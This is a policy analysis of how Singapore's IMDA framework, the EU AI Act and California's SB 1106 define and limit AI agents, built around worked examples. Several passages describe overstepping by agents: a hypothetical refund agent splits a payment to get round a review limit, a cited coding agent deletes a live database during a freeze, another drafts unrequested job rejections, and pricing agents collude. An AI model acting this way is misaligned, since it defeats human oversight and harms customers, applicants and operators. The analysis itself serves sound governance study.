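IMDA uses two variables to describe what an agent can do. An agent's action space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

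An organisation describes an agent's action space by first asking which systems the agent can reach. Some agents can use only a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't affect anything outside it. Others can reach the organisation's internal systems or outside services. The organisation then asks whether the agent can change data in those systems or only read it.

Autonomy also has two parts: the agent's instructions and human involvement. An agent may have to follow a detailed procedure, or it may use its own judgement to plan. For human involvement, IMDA adapts the levels that Feng and colleagues proposed. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment over a set amount. At the highest level, people only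 observe, and may audit the agent's actions afterwards.

An agent can have a lot of autonomy but a small action space, or the reverse. One of IMDA's examples is a coding agent that can search and read any file without asking but can't write to files or reach external systems. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or according to a fixed procedure.

IMDA's framework improves on OpenAI's agenticness by treating what a system has access to as a separate component. But IMDA's "autonomy", like agenticness, combines a system's freedom to choose its steps with the supervision it gets. An agent that plans everything itself under constant supervision could get the same rating as an unsupervised agent that follows a strict procedure, though they would probably fail in different ways.

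### How an organisation assesses and limits them

IMDA tells organisations to assess the likelihood of something going wrong and the impact if it does. Action space mostly affects impact. An error matters more if the agent can see sensitive data, write to a database or do things that are hard to undo, and if the task leaves little room for error. Autonomy affects likelihood, because a freer agent is less predictable. Complex tasks also make errors more likely. Access to external systems affects both impact and likelihood, since the agent can damage those systems and attackers can use them to feed it instructions.

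The framework gives no weights or scores, so two companies could reasonably rate the same agent differently. Dayos, a business software company featured in one of IMDA's case studies, made its own scale, scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and releases of software to live systems. Under Dayos's rules, the coding agent in the shop could not publish its own repair.

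IMDA recommends limiting an agent's action space by giving it only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a coding assistant with up-to-date documentation may not need web search. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. An organisation can limit an agent's autonomy by writing a procedure for it to follow and requiring approval at certain points. IMDA also recommends having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

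Version 1.5 adds that organisations should generally prefer limits that don't depend on the model following instructions, as Nannini and colleagues also recommend for access to tools. If an agent must follow steps in a certain order, building that order into the software is more reliable than describing it in a prompt. A company that took this advice far enough would end up with a fixed workflow, which the new version says may suit some uses better than an agent.

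### Other changes in version 1.5

More than 60 companies gave IMDA feedback on the first version. The second version adds controls and logging to the list of an agent's usual components. Because the list covers only what is usual, a system without guardrails can still be an agent, whereas OpenAI's guides require guardrails. The second version also adds two factors that make errors more likely: system complexity, such as when several agents work together, and the use of agents that an outside company supplies or runs.

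The framework's advice on human approval is also more specific. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, and how long they take to decide. Few rejections and fast decisions may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them, although few rejections could also mean that the agent performs well.

Chmura (2026), in *Agentic AI*, criticised the January version for leaving open questions about security, accountability and risks that extend beyond a single organisation. Version 1.5 adds a section on these wider risks. For example, pricing agents at competing companies might watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. But most of the advice is still for one organisation managing its own agents, and no single company could detect or stop such collusion by limiting its agent's permissions.

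### Two refund systems with the same payment access

Suppose a shop gives two systems the same access to its payment software. Each can read customers' orders and send up to S$200 at a time to the card that paid for an order. The first is the refund workflow. The second is an agent that decides what to look up, what to ask the customer, how much to pay and when to close the case. Applied to both, IMDA's advice gives roughly these results:

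| | Refund workflow | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action space | Read orders, pay up to S$200 at a time | The same |
| Impact of an error | Lost money, exposed customer data | The same |
| Autonomy | Low, because the code fixes the steps | High, unless the shop imposes a procedure |
| Likelihood of an error | Lower | Higher |
| Limits | Minimum access to data and payments | The same, plus a set procedure, limits on repeated payments and alerts for unusual behaviour |
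| Tests | Mainly whether the model sorts complaints correctly | Also whether it picks the right tools, follows policy and copes with errors |

A customer with a valid claim asks for S$300. The workflow's code passes the case to a member of staff because the amount is over the limit. Given the same request, the agent tries to pay S$300 and, when the payment software rejects the payment, sends S$150 twice.

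Both payments are within the agent's permissions. If the shop set the limit so that staff would review large refunds, the agent has defeated the limit's purpose. If the limit was only a technical restriction on single transfers, the agent has solved the customer's problem sensibly. The permissions are the same either way, so an assessor who read only them could not tell whether the agent had done something wrong.

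The shop can fix this by capping the total refund for each order at S$200 and enforcing the cap in the payment software. IMDA's case study of the data privacy company Terminal 3 describes a payroll agent with a similar limit. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware outside the agent blocks any action that exceeds the agent's authority.

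With total refunds capped at S$200 per order, neither refund system can pay more than that, however it chooses its steps. The difference in agency therefore hardly affects the largest possible loss unless the limits leave gaps, in which case it matters a great deal. It still affects the likelihood of a loss, because the cap allows up to S$200,000 in refunds across 1,000 orders and doesn't determine how much of that would go to people with no valid claim.

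Human approval would narrow the difference further, but IMDA's position on payments is not entirely clear. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need it. MDDI (2026) was stricter in a written answer to Parliament, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. If every payment counts as irreversible, a person would have to review every refund the agent makes.

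The lack of a definition matters here because, if the workflow isn't an agent, the advice on review doesn't apply to it, even though it sends the same money to the same customers. The shop would do better to choose which refunds to review based on their size, whichever system issues them.

### What a list of permissions leaves out

Permissions have a big practical advantage over goal-directedness because people can check them. An auditor can read the access settings, attempt a forbidden payment and see whether the software blocks it. IMDA recommends this kind of test for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act through a user's accounts. The test would give the same result whether the company called its product an agent or a workflow.

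Checking an agent's list of tools is less informative when one tool can do almost anything. IMDA notes that a computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, can take any action a person could take with a computer and browser. Its list might have a single entry. Giving an agent a password causes a similar problem, because the agent can then do whatever the account holder can do online. In November 2026, the head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, advised consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts. According to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026), the reason was that too few safeguards exist to keep such tools within their users' instructions.

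A precise list of permissions doesn't show how a system will use them. Google and several Singapore agencies tested a computer-use agent that helped people apply for social assistance. They observed that, in a significant number of cases, it entered irrelevant personal details along with the relevant ones. Its recorded reasoning sometimes treated the irrelevant details as relevant, or assumed that everything had to be included. Tighter access would not have been an easy solution, because the agent needed to read personal details and fill in forms to do its job.

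Autonomy is also harder to verify than action space, because it depends partly on instructions, and only testing can show whether the model follows them. IMDA recommends testing whether agents follow policies, call tools correctly and respond well to errors. A test in which a tool fails halfway through a job is close to the simple evidence of adaptation described earlier, though IMDA's aim is to assess the agent's reliability, not to determine whether it is an agent.

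Singapore has since put more emphasis on how agents behave. The government released a starter kit in October, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The kit checks which tools an agent used, which data it accessed and what decisions it made.

### Legal duties that still apply

The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Many of the relevant laws apply whether or not a system is an agent. The Personal Data Protection Act covers AI systems that collect, use or disclose personal data, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, so the shop has the same data protection duties for both refund systems. Employers that use AI tools will also have to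 comply with the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act, as MDDI (2026) told Parliament in July.

Banks also have guidelines on AI risk from MAS, which were issued in October 2026 and take effect a year later. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026), so a bank would not have to classify its refund system before applying them. The guidelines set out what supervisors expect and are not a statute. Institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies supply (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents (Benicia Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

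MAS is also developing a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and record the agent's actions. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) describes it as joint work with financial institutions and AI firms. This check could stop an agent that had no authority to pay, but it would stop the second S$150 payment only if the agent's authority included a limit on total spending.

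It is unclear when any of the framework's advice might become compulsory. In May 2026, the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would keep monitoring them, but it did not say what would lead to enforceable standards. In October 2025, MDDI (2025) had said that existing rules applied to agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them. Elysia Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that a minister gave Parliament almost the same answer a year later.

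## European Union: rules for AI systems with no category for agents

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no category for agents. Unlike Singapore's framework, which is about agents, the Act is binding. Its requirements for a product depend mostly on what the product is for, and partly on how capable the underlying model is.

### What counts as an AI system

The definition in Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". These systems operate "for explicit or implicit objectives" and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. They may adapt after deployment but don't have to.

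"Varying levels of autonomy" sounds like a scale. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), however, it works as a low threshold. The only systems that fail it are those designed to run entirely under manual control. A program that waits for a person to type something, and then produces an output that nobody specified exactly, is autonomous enough. The chat assistant therefore passes, and so does a coding agent that needs approval for every command. Autonomy above this minimum matters later, when the provider decides how much human oversight the system needs. (The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.)

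The Act's inference requirement excludes far more systems than its autonomy requirement does. A system that only executes rules written by people doesn't infer in the Act's sense, so the thermostat is not an AI system. The refund workflow qualifies because its language model learned from data how to sort complaints, even though programmers fixed every step around it. The recommender and the coding agent also qualify. The Commission says that inference concerns how developers built a system as well as what the system does in use, which explains why a rigid workflow can qualify.

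The Commission excludes from the Act's definition a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to, although elsewhere in its guidelines it counts search methods among AI techniques. By the formal criteria, this program is a fairly clear agent. It passes the causal test because it would choose different moves if someone changed the rules of chess and entered the new rules. The goal of winning also predicts its moves well. Yet the Act's definition includes a refund workflow that does not adapt when the consequences of its actions change.

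Such borderline cases may not matter much in practice. Linklaters lawyers, writing on Conventus Law, complain that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey", but add that the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be an AI system. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

### Objectives and goal-directedness

Most descriptions of agents mention objectives. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources in an OECD review did so. The Commission's guidelines are more specific than most because they distinguish explicit from implicit objectives. Developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are unstated but may be deduced from the system's behaviour. They can arise from the training data or from the system's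 interaction with its environment.

The distinction between explicit and implicit objectives is close to the one between the two versions of MacDermott and colleagues' score. One version is for a known goal, and the other searches a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The recommender could have both kinds of objective. Its explicit objective is the reward it gets when users watch to the end. If training also led it to shift users' tastes towards videos that people tend to finish, an assessor might deduce a second, implicit objective from how its recommendations changed over time.

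But a system can score zero, while almost every system has an objective in the Commission's sense, since "sorting complaints accurately" counts as one. The guidelines also don't explain how to deduce an implicit objective, for example through experiments like those the causal test requires.

This vagueness does little harm in a broad definition, where the wording mainly stops a provider from arguing that its system has no objective because nobody wrote one down. It would be little help in drafting a rule specifically for agents, because it hardly distinguishes one system from another.

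The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, and the purpose of helping one department with certain tasks. Under the Act's recitals, the two can differ. This improves on definitions that assume an agent pursues whatever its user or developer wants, but the Act's heaviest duties depend on the intended purpose, not the objectives.

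### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission writes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short page on its help desk for the Act, that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things. It finds broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may affect that environment. A thermostat also fits this description, but this has no consequences because the Commission relies on the Act's existing definitions.

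An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently. It usually also has an interface, which normally makes it an AI system. The Commission concludes that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover AI agents", and that both sets of rules apply. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, took a similar position in April 2026, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

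The Commission draws attention to two of the rules for AI systems, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Developers may need to build safeguards into an agent to comply. A sales agent, for instance, might need limits on how it deals with customers who mention being in debt. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

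### Autonomy and tool use in models

The Act has no threshold for agents, but agent-like traits can increase the duties of the company that makes a model. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission writes that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation, so a model trained with less computing power could come under the stricter rules because it works well as an agent.

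Providers of these models must manage systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how they can do so. The Commission lists seven passages in the Code's safety and security chapter as examples of how this work covers a model's autonomous capabilities and agentic use. A provider following the Code must therefore consider what its model could do with tools as well as the text it produces.

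Osmond and Jego's objection to regulating only the most advanced models is somewhat persuasive here. A designation applies to a model, and the Commission is unlikely to designate an old, small model even if somebody runs it in a loop with write access to a database. The rules for AI systems would still cover the resulting product, but they require little unless its purpose is high-risk.

### When the duties apply

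In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's heaviest duties. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems were late. Duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. They had already begun in August 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system* (2025) notes. The last two rows of the table give the new dates for high-risk systems, taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

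| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
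| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but it could not enforce the duties that apply to them before 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change that date, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

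Until December 2027, a company can therefore sell an agent that screens job applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though data protection law still applies.

### The coding agent and its intended purpose

Few of the Act's duties apply to a coding agent that repairs a shop's payment software. The National Law Review's list of high-risk areas for stand-alone systems includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and a shop's payment software doesn't obviously belong to any of these. Nannini and colleagues list the transparency rules as applying to coding agents in general. They add the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, if the agent's code goes into such products.

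If the provider sold the same agent, with the same model, scaffold and tools, for screening job applications, the agent would be high-risk. From December 2027, the provider would have to meet requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, among others.

Intended purpose works well as a test for products with a narrow use. But a coding agent can do almost anything a person can do by writing and running programs, so it can easily do work its provider never mentioned. Suppose a manager in the shop tells it to rank 200 job applications in a shared folder. The agent writes a short script, runs it and returns a ranked list.

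Article 25 of the Act partly covers this case. A company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shop might therefore become the provider of a recruitment system without noticing, although it could argue that a single request doesn't change the system's intended purpose.

The Act is harder to apply when nobody asks for the ranking. The manager tells the agent to clear a backlog of files by Monday, and the agent finds the applications, ranks them and drafts rejection emails. Neither the provider nor the shop intended this use, so it's hard to say that anyone changed the agent's purpose. The agent has done the kind of work that the high-risk rules address, but legally it may still be a programming tool.

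Osmond and Jego see this as a basic flaw in the Act. The Act relies on a fixed purpose and on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so they consider all its intermediate actions unforeseeable. That goes too far, because a provider can predict that an agent with access to a shared folder may read whatever is in it, even if it can't predict each command. It is much harder for the provider to predict which folders a customer will connect, and the customer is better placed to do that.

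The 2026 amendment also makes the provider's stated purpose more important for AI in regulated products, which can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the amendment's recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for efficiency, convenience or automation don't have one. A provider could therefore sell a factory maintenance agent as an efficiency tool, and the agent would have no safety function even if it could change settings that keep workers safe. It would fall outside the high-risk rules for products unless another part of the definition covered it.

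Agents that start out as high-risk can also change their behaviour in use. Nannini and colleagues ask where expected adaptation ends and "substantial modification", a legal term in the Act, begins. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

Whether an agent has adapted depends on what counts as its input, an ambiguity that also affects the causal test. The European Commission defines adaptiveness as self-learning that may lead a system to give different results for the same inputs. A coding agent with a frozen model and a growing file of notes fits this definition if "input" means only the user's request, but not if it also includes the notes.

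### When different companies supply the model, the tools and the work

Often one company trains the model, another builds the coding agent around it, and a shop uses the agent. Nannini and colleagues read the Act as regulating the model and the agent separately in such cases. The company that trained the model has the duties for general-purpose models. The company that built the agent is the provider of an AI system, and the shop, as the organisation using that system, is its deployer. If the system is high-risk, the provider and the deployer each have their own duties. A shop that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer.

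Osmond and Jego think the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an open-weight model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The distinction still holds on Nannini and colleagues' reading, because this deployer has built a new AI system and become its provider.

The legal effect of smaller changes is less clear. Suppose the shop buys a finished coding agent and connects it to the shop's personnel files. The shop has greatly enlarged what IMDA would call the agent's action space, without writing any code. The Act has no equivalent concept, so the new access has legal effect only if it also changes the system's purpose or amounts to a substantial modification.

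Who supervises an AI system also depends on which companies made it. Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office generally has exclusive responsibility for a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and its general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore supervise a coding agent from the company that trained its model, while a national authority would supervise a rival agent built on a licensed model. The two agents might look the same to the shop, which would answer to a national authority whichever one it used. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office can supervise, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

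The Commission could also supervise the recommender if it is part of a very large online platform. Supervision then starts from the risk assessments and audits that the platform already has to carry out under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. NIST's definition of an agent excludes this recommender, but in the EU the platform's size brings extra scrutiny whether or not the recommender counts as an agent.

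### One agent or several

European bodies have also described agents in documents with no legal force, and some of these documents tie "agentic AI" to the number of agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), a survey of emerging technologies, describes an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals, and agentic AI as a system that coordinates several agents to achieve larger ones. The report gives the hypothetical example of a medical system in which one agent examines scans, another retrieves the patient's records, a third suggests diagnoses and requests tests, and a fourth coordinates the other three.

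The EDPS noted that most practical applications were individual agents doing tasks such as writing code under substantial human oversight, and concluded that they "cannot be considered Agentic AI". The coding agent in the shop is not agentic AI by this standard, though it fits most of the rest of the description because it plans, uses tools, and corrects its mistakes without step-by-step instructions. The report's foreword gives a broader one-sentence definition, which covers systems that make decisions, take actions and achieve goals without constant human intervention, and doesn't require several agents.

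The European Commission commissioned a report on Europe's agentic AI landscape, which the StepUp StartUps consortium published in January 2026. As Osmond and Jego quote it, the report describes agentic AI as a multi-agent system in which each agent does one part of the work. Other texts from EU bodies don't require more than one agent. CORDIS's *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors*, a call for research proposals, describes agents as autonomous systems that use a large model to plan, use tools and act. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, quotes the Commission describing agents as software "not directly controlled by a human". A coding agent that needs approval for every command might not meet that condition.

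National data protection authorities also count single agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. This definition is broad enough to include the refund workflow and perhaps the chat assistant.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives a narrower and more useful description in a report on future technology, although the UK is outside the EU and the report is not formal guidance. The ICO says a model becomes agentic when developers connect it to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems, and how agentic it is can vary greatly with the tools. The resulting system is likely to have some capacity for perception, planning, action, and learning or memory. It can consist of a single agent or combine several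 into a multi-agent system.

The ICO's report leaves out chatbots without tools and agents that "cannot learn and implement new approaches", so the refund workflow would probably fall outside it. The ICO contrasts traditional software, which typically solves a problem in a fixed way, with agentic AI, which might find different ways to reach a goal. This is closer to counterfactual adaptation than anything in the Act's definition, where adaptiveness is optional. However, the ICO doesn't say how to test for this ability.

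The number of agents makes no difference under any of the formal criteria. The causal test needs only one decision and one outcome. Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges decisions that serve exactly the same goal, so it would count the EDPS's four medical agents as one if they shared a goal. MacDermott and colleagues' score is the same whether one model makes all the choices or several models share them, as long as each choice depends on the same information. Orseau and colleagues' observer has access only to inputs and outputs, which may not show how many models are inside.

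The number of agents can still matter for risk. The EDPS worries that agents will pass personal data to one another and combine it into detailed profiles, and people may find it harder to trace a decision through four systems than through one. These risks justify asking companies how many agents they use, but not exempting those that use only one. If duties began at two agents, a provider could avoid them by giving all four medical tasks to one model in a single loop. Osmond and Jego point out that one model with write access to a database can do more harm than several models that only exchange messages.

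### Is technology-neutral wording enough?

An advantage of the Commission's approach, shared by the draft standards, is that renaming a product doesn't take it outside the rules. Legislators also don't have to revise the definition whenever developers find a new way to build agents. Nannini and colleagues support this approach and find that an agent satisfies every part of Article 3(1). They think the Act already deals in principle with the risks that agents increase.

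Critics of the Act mostly accept that it covers agents but doubt that its rules suit them. The Future Society expects the technical standards to fall short, and in October 2025 the European policy committee of the ACM, a computing association, similarly questioned whether existing oversight is adequate. Nannini and colleagues describe a body of legal scholarship that finds three of the Act's assumptions hard to sustain: that AI comes as separate products, that a product's risks stay the same, and that each company has a fixed role. In the example of the backlog of files, the shop's programming tool becomes a recruitment tool over a weekend, so its risks change, contrary to the second assumption.

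Osmond and Jego would add a technical definition of agentic AI as a system that pursues defined goals by perceiving, planning and acting over several steps, with minimal human intervention. The definition also requires the system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails", so it has the same flaw as OpenAI's customer guides. They drew it from companies' documentation, in which guardrails are a selling point.

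A better definition would change little unless legislators attached duties to it. The coding agent that ranked the applications is already an AI system, and calling it an agent wouldn't make it high-risk. Requiring every agent to record its external actions would help, but legislators could impose the same duty on any AI system with write access to other software. The critics have a stronger case against the Act's reliance on intended purpose than against its lack of a category for agents.

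### Listing what an agent does

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers start from an agent's actions. They argue that most agents share a similar design, so the design is much less useful for identifying which laws apply than the field in which the agent works, the kinds of external action it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. Under their proposal, the provider draws up an inventory of the agent's external actions and checks each entry against the AI Act and other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

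Based on the laws they list for common types of agent, an inventory for the coding agent might include these entries:

| Action | People affected | Rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reads customers' orders while tracing a fault | Customers | GDPR |
| Publishes code that becomes part of a digital product | Users of the product | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Answers customers' questions about the fault | Customers | The AI Act's transparency duties, GDPR |
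| Ranks job applications | Applicants | The AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027, GDPR limits on automated decisions |

The inventory avoids most arguments about what an agent is, and it would alert a provider to the last entry before any applicant lost a chance at a job. It also suits EU law, under which several laws can apply to one product for different reasons. However, it is a compliance method and doesn't change the law, so the AI Act would still classify the coding agent by its intended purpose.

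An inventory also depends on its author foreseeing what the agent will do. For an agent that can run any command, much like the computer-use agents that IMDA describes, the inventory could have a single entry, "runs commands". The provider could restrict the commands to reduce the possible actions, or log what the agent does and compare the log with the inventory. In the shop, the log would show the agent opening the job applications, and someone could stop it before any rejections went out. But the Act's logging requirement is one of the high-risk duties, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that its provider had sold only for programming.

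## Bills in California and the US Congress

California came close in 2026 to passing a legal definition of agentic AI, which the European Commission considers unnecessary. State senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill, SB 1106, would have attached almost no duties to the definition. In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It defines the AI systems it covers by their capabilities, whether or not they are agents.

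### From data brokers to agentic AI

Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February as a bill on how quickly data brokers must delete people's records. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 19 May under the title "Data brokers", according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026). In June, Cabaldon replaced the text with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence", so the full Senate never voted on the definition.

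Cabaldon argued that lawmakers who can't distinguish kinds of AI may regulate some tools too much and others too little. *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, gives an example of the risk. During a freeze on changes in 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database containing the data of more than 1,200 executives.

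### The competing definitions

The June text required agentic AI to be "stochastic", meaning that chance plays a part in its output. The system also had to be capable of all of the following:

- working towards multistep or abstract objectives by dividing up or delegating the work as it goes, possibly changing its behaviour in response to outcomes
- taking actions, such as running code, using outside tools, buying things or logging in to accounts
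- "egressing the network or shell" of the system or its user, which presumably means reaching beyond the computer network or command-line environment it runs in.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, supported the bill on the condition that this definition be changed. It objected that "stochastic" describes current language models but not every agent, and that enforcers would have to establish how random a system was before they could apply any rule. It also objected to requiring all three abilities, and to details such as purchases and network egress, which it thought were too narrow or likely to become outdated.

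CAIDP is right about "stochastic". A developer can usually set a language model to pick its most probable next word every time, which removes most of the randomness but not the ability to delete a database. CAIDP's example of a system that would fail the three-part test is less convincing. The system is supposed to access external services without leaving its network, but accessing them normally involves sending data out of the network. An agent that works entirely inside one company's network is a better example, since it could delete every customer record there and still not meet the June definition.

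CAIDP's own draft drops "stochastic" and requires only one of three abilities. Two are close to the first two in the June text, and the other is planning and carrying out tasks towards a defined goal with little or no human intervention. However, the draft applies only to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would exclude an agent working alone, which is a bigger gap than any CAIDP found.

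The committee adopted a second definition from Cabaldon instead, and GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces it alongside the June one. It has no reference to chance and no requirement to leave a network. Purchases, code and the rest are now only examples of acting in the world. (The last example breaks off in the middle, at "operating outside its own", apparently because someone left out a noun.)

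| | June text | CAIDP's draft | July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | "Stochastic" AI, alone or with other agentic AI | AI as state law defines it, with several coordinated agents | Any AI system |
| Planning | Required | Sufficient by itself | Required |
| Adjusting to results | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Taking actions | Required | Sufficient by itself | Required |
| Leaving its network or shell | Required | Not required | At most an example |

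The July text also comes closer to a formal criterion of agency than the AI Act does. It requires a system to be capable of "adjusting its own behavior based on results" without waiting for the user's instruction or consent, whereas the June text mentioned this only as a possibility. The July requirement resembles counterfactual adaptation, but its wording is loose, because an agent that merely repeats a failed command has arguably adjusted to the result.

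The committee's analysts called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and sketched their own, which covers AI systems "composed of one or more agents" that can divide up tasks, adapt to changing conditions and act towards complex objectives. The phrase "one or more" avoids CAIDP's mistake, but the analysts don't define "agents".

The analysts wanted a broad definition because other laws would probably borrow it. California's definition of AI took effect in January 2025, and 18 months later it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes. The analysts argued that lawmakers can more easily narrow a broad term for a particular statute than widen a narrow one. This is sensible as long as later lawmakers remember to narrow it. Covering a harmless system adds only a few lines to a government report, but it could cost a company a lot of money under a law with fines.

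### Which words change the result

Applied to three of the test systems, the definitions give these results:

| Test system | June text | CAIDP's draft | July text | Analysts' sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund workflow | No | No | No | No |
| Recommender | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Coding agent on live systems | Usually | Only if it combines several agents | Yes | Yes |

The refund workflow does not meet the definitions in the June and July texts because programmers, not the system, divided the job into steps. In CAIDP's draft, only the words "multiple coordinated AI agents" exclude it. Without those words, the workflow would qualify just by paying refunds, which counts as taking action.

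The requirement to divide up tasks matters most for the recommender, which picks one item after another and never breaks its goal into tasks. It does adjust to results without asking anyone, and its goal of keeping people watching arguably takes many steps. If the July text required only a multistep goal, adjustment to results and action in the world, the recommender would have a good claim to be agentic AI, at least if its continuing training counted as part of the system.

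The coding agent meets the June text if its output is partly random and it can reach beyond its own network. A company could therefore take it outside the definition by changing one setting or confining it to the company's network. Neither change would matter under the July text. A company might instead point to the approval prompt, because an agent that asks before every command does wait for consent. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how "can" is read, a problem that also arises in OpenAI's definition of agenticness. If a user can turn the prompt off, the system is still capable of working without consent.

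Both of Cabaldon's texts also exclude certain systems that only respond to direct prompts. The July text excludes such a system only if it "lacks network egress or shell access". This is probably meant for chatbots that have neither, but a lawyer could read it as covering systems that lack only one. A company might then argue that its coding agent is excluded because it has no internet access and only responds to the instruction that started the job. The wording "has neither network egress nor shell access" would remove the ambiguity. Replacing "or" with "and" would not help much, because "lacks A and B" is just as ambiguous.

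### What the definition would have triggered

SB 1106 would have given new duties to two state bodies but not to companies. California's Office of Emergency Services already analyses how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The bill would have required any recommendations in that analysis about changes in AI technology to include agentic AI. The Department of Technology, which keeps an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, would have had to add the agentic AI that agencies use, develop or buy.

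The inventory would have changed more in practice. It already covers software that helps make decisions about people's housing, jobs, credit or health care, among other things. It could therefore include a fixed workflow that sorts applications for public housing, even though that workflow is not an agent. It probably leaves out a coding agent that maintains an agency's payment software, because that agent makes no such decisions. SB 1106 would have added the coding agent to the inventory. Agencies would have had to describe what the agent can decide, the alternatives to using it and any measures against its risks. In the committee's draft, however, the duty to list the categories of data a system uses, which are among the most useful things to know about an agent, still applied only to automated decision systems.

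The bill had no registered opposition, and the privacy committee approved it 12 to 0. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists the outcome on 13 August as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. The bill died when the two-year legislative session ended on 31 August.

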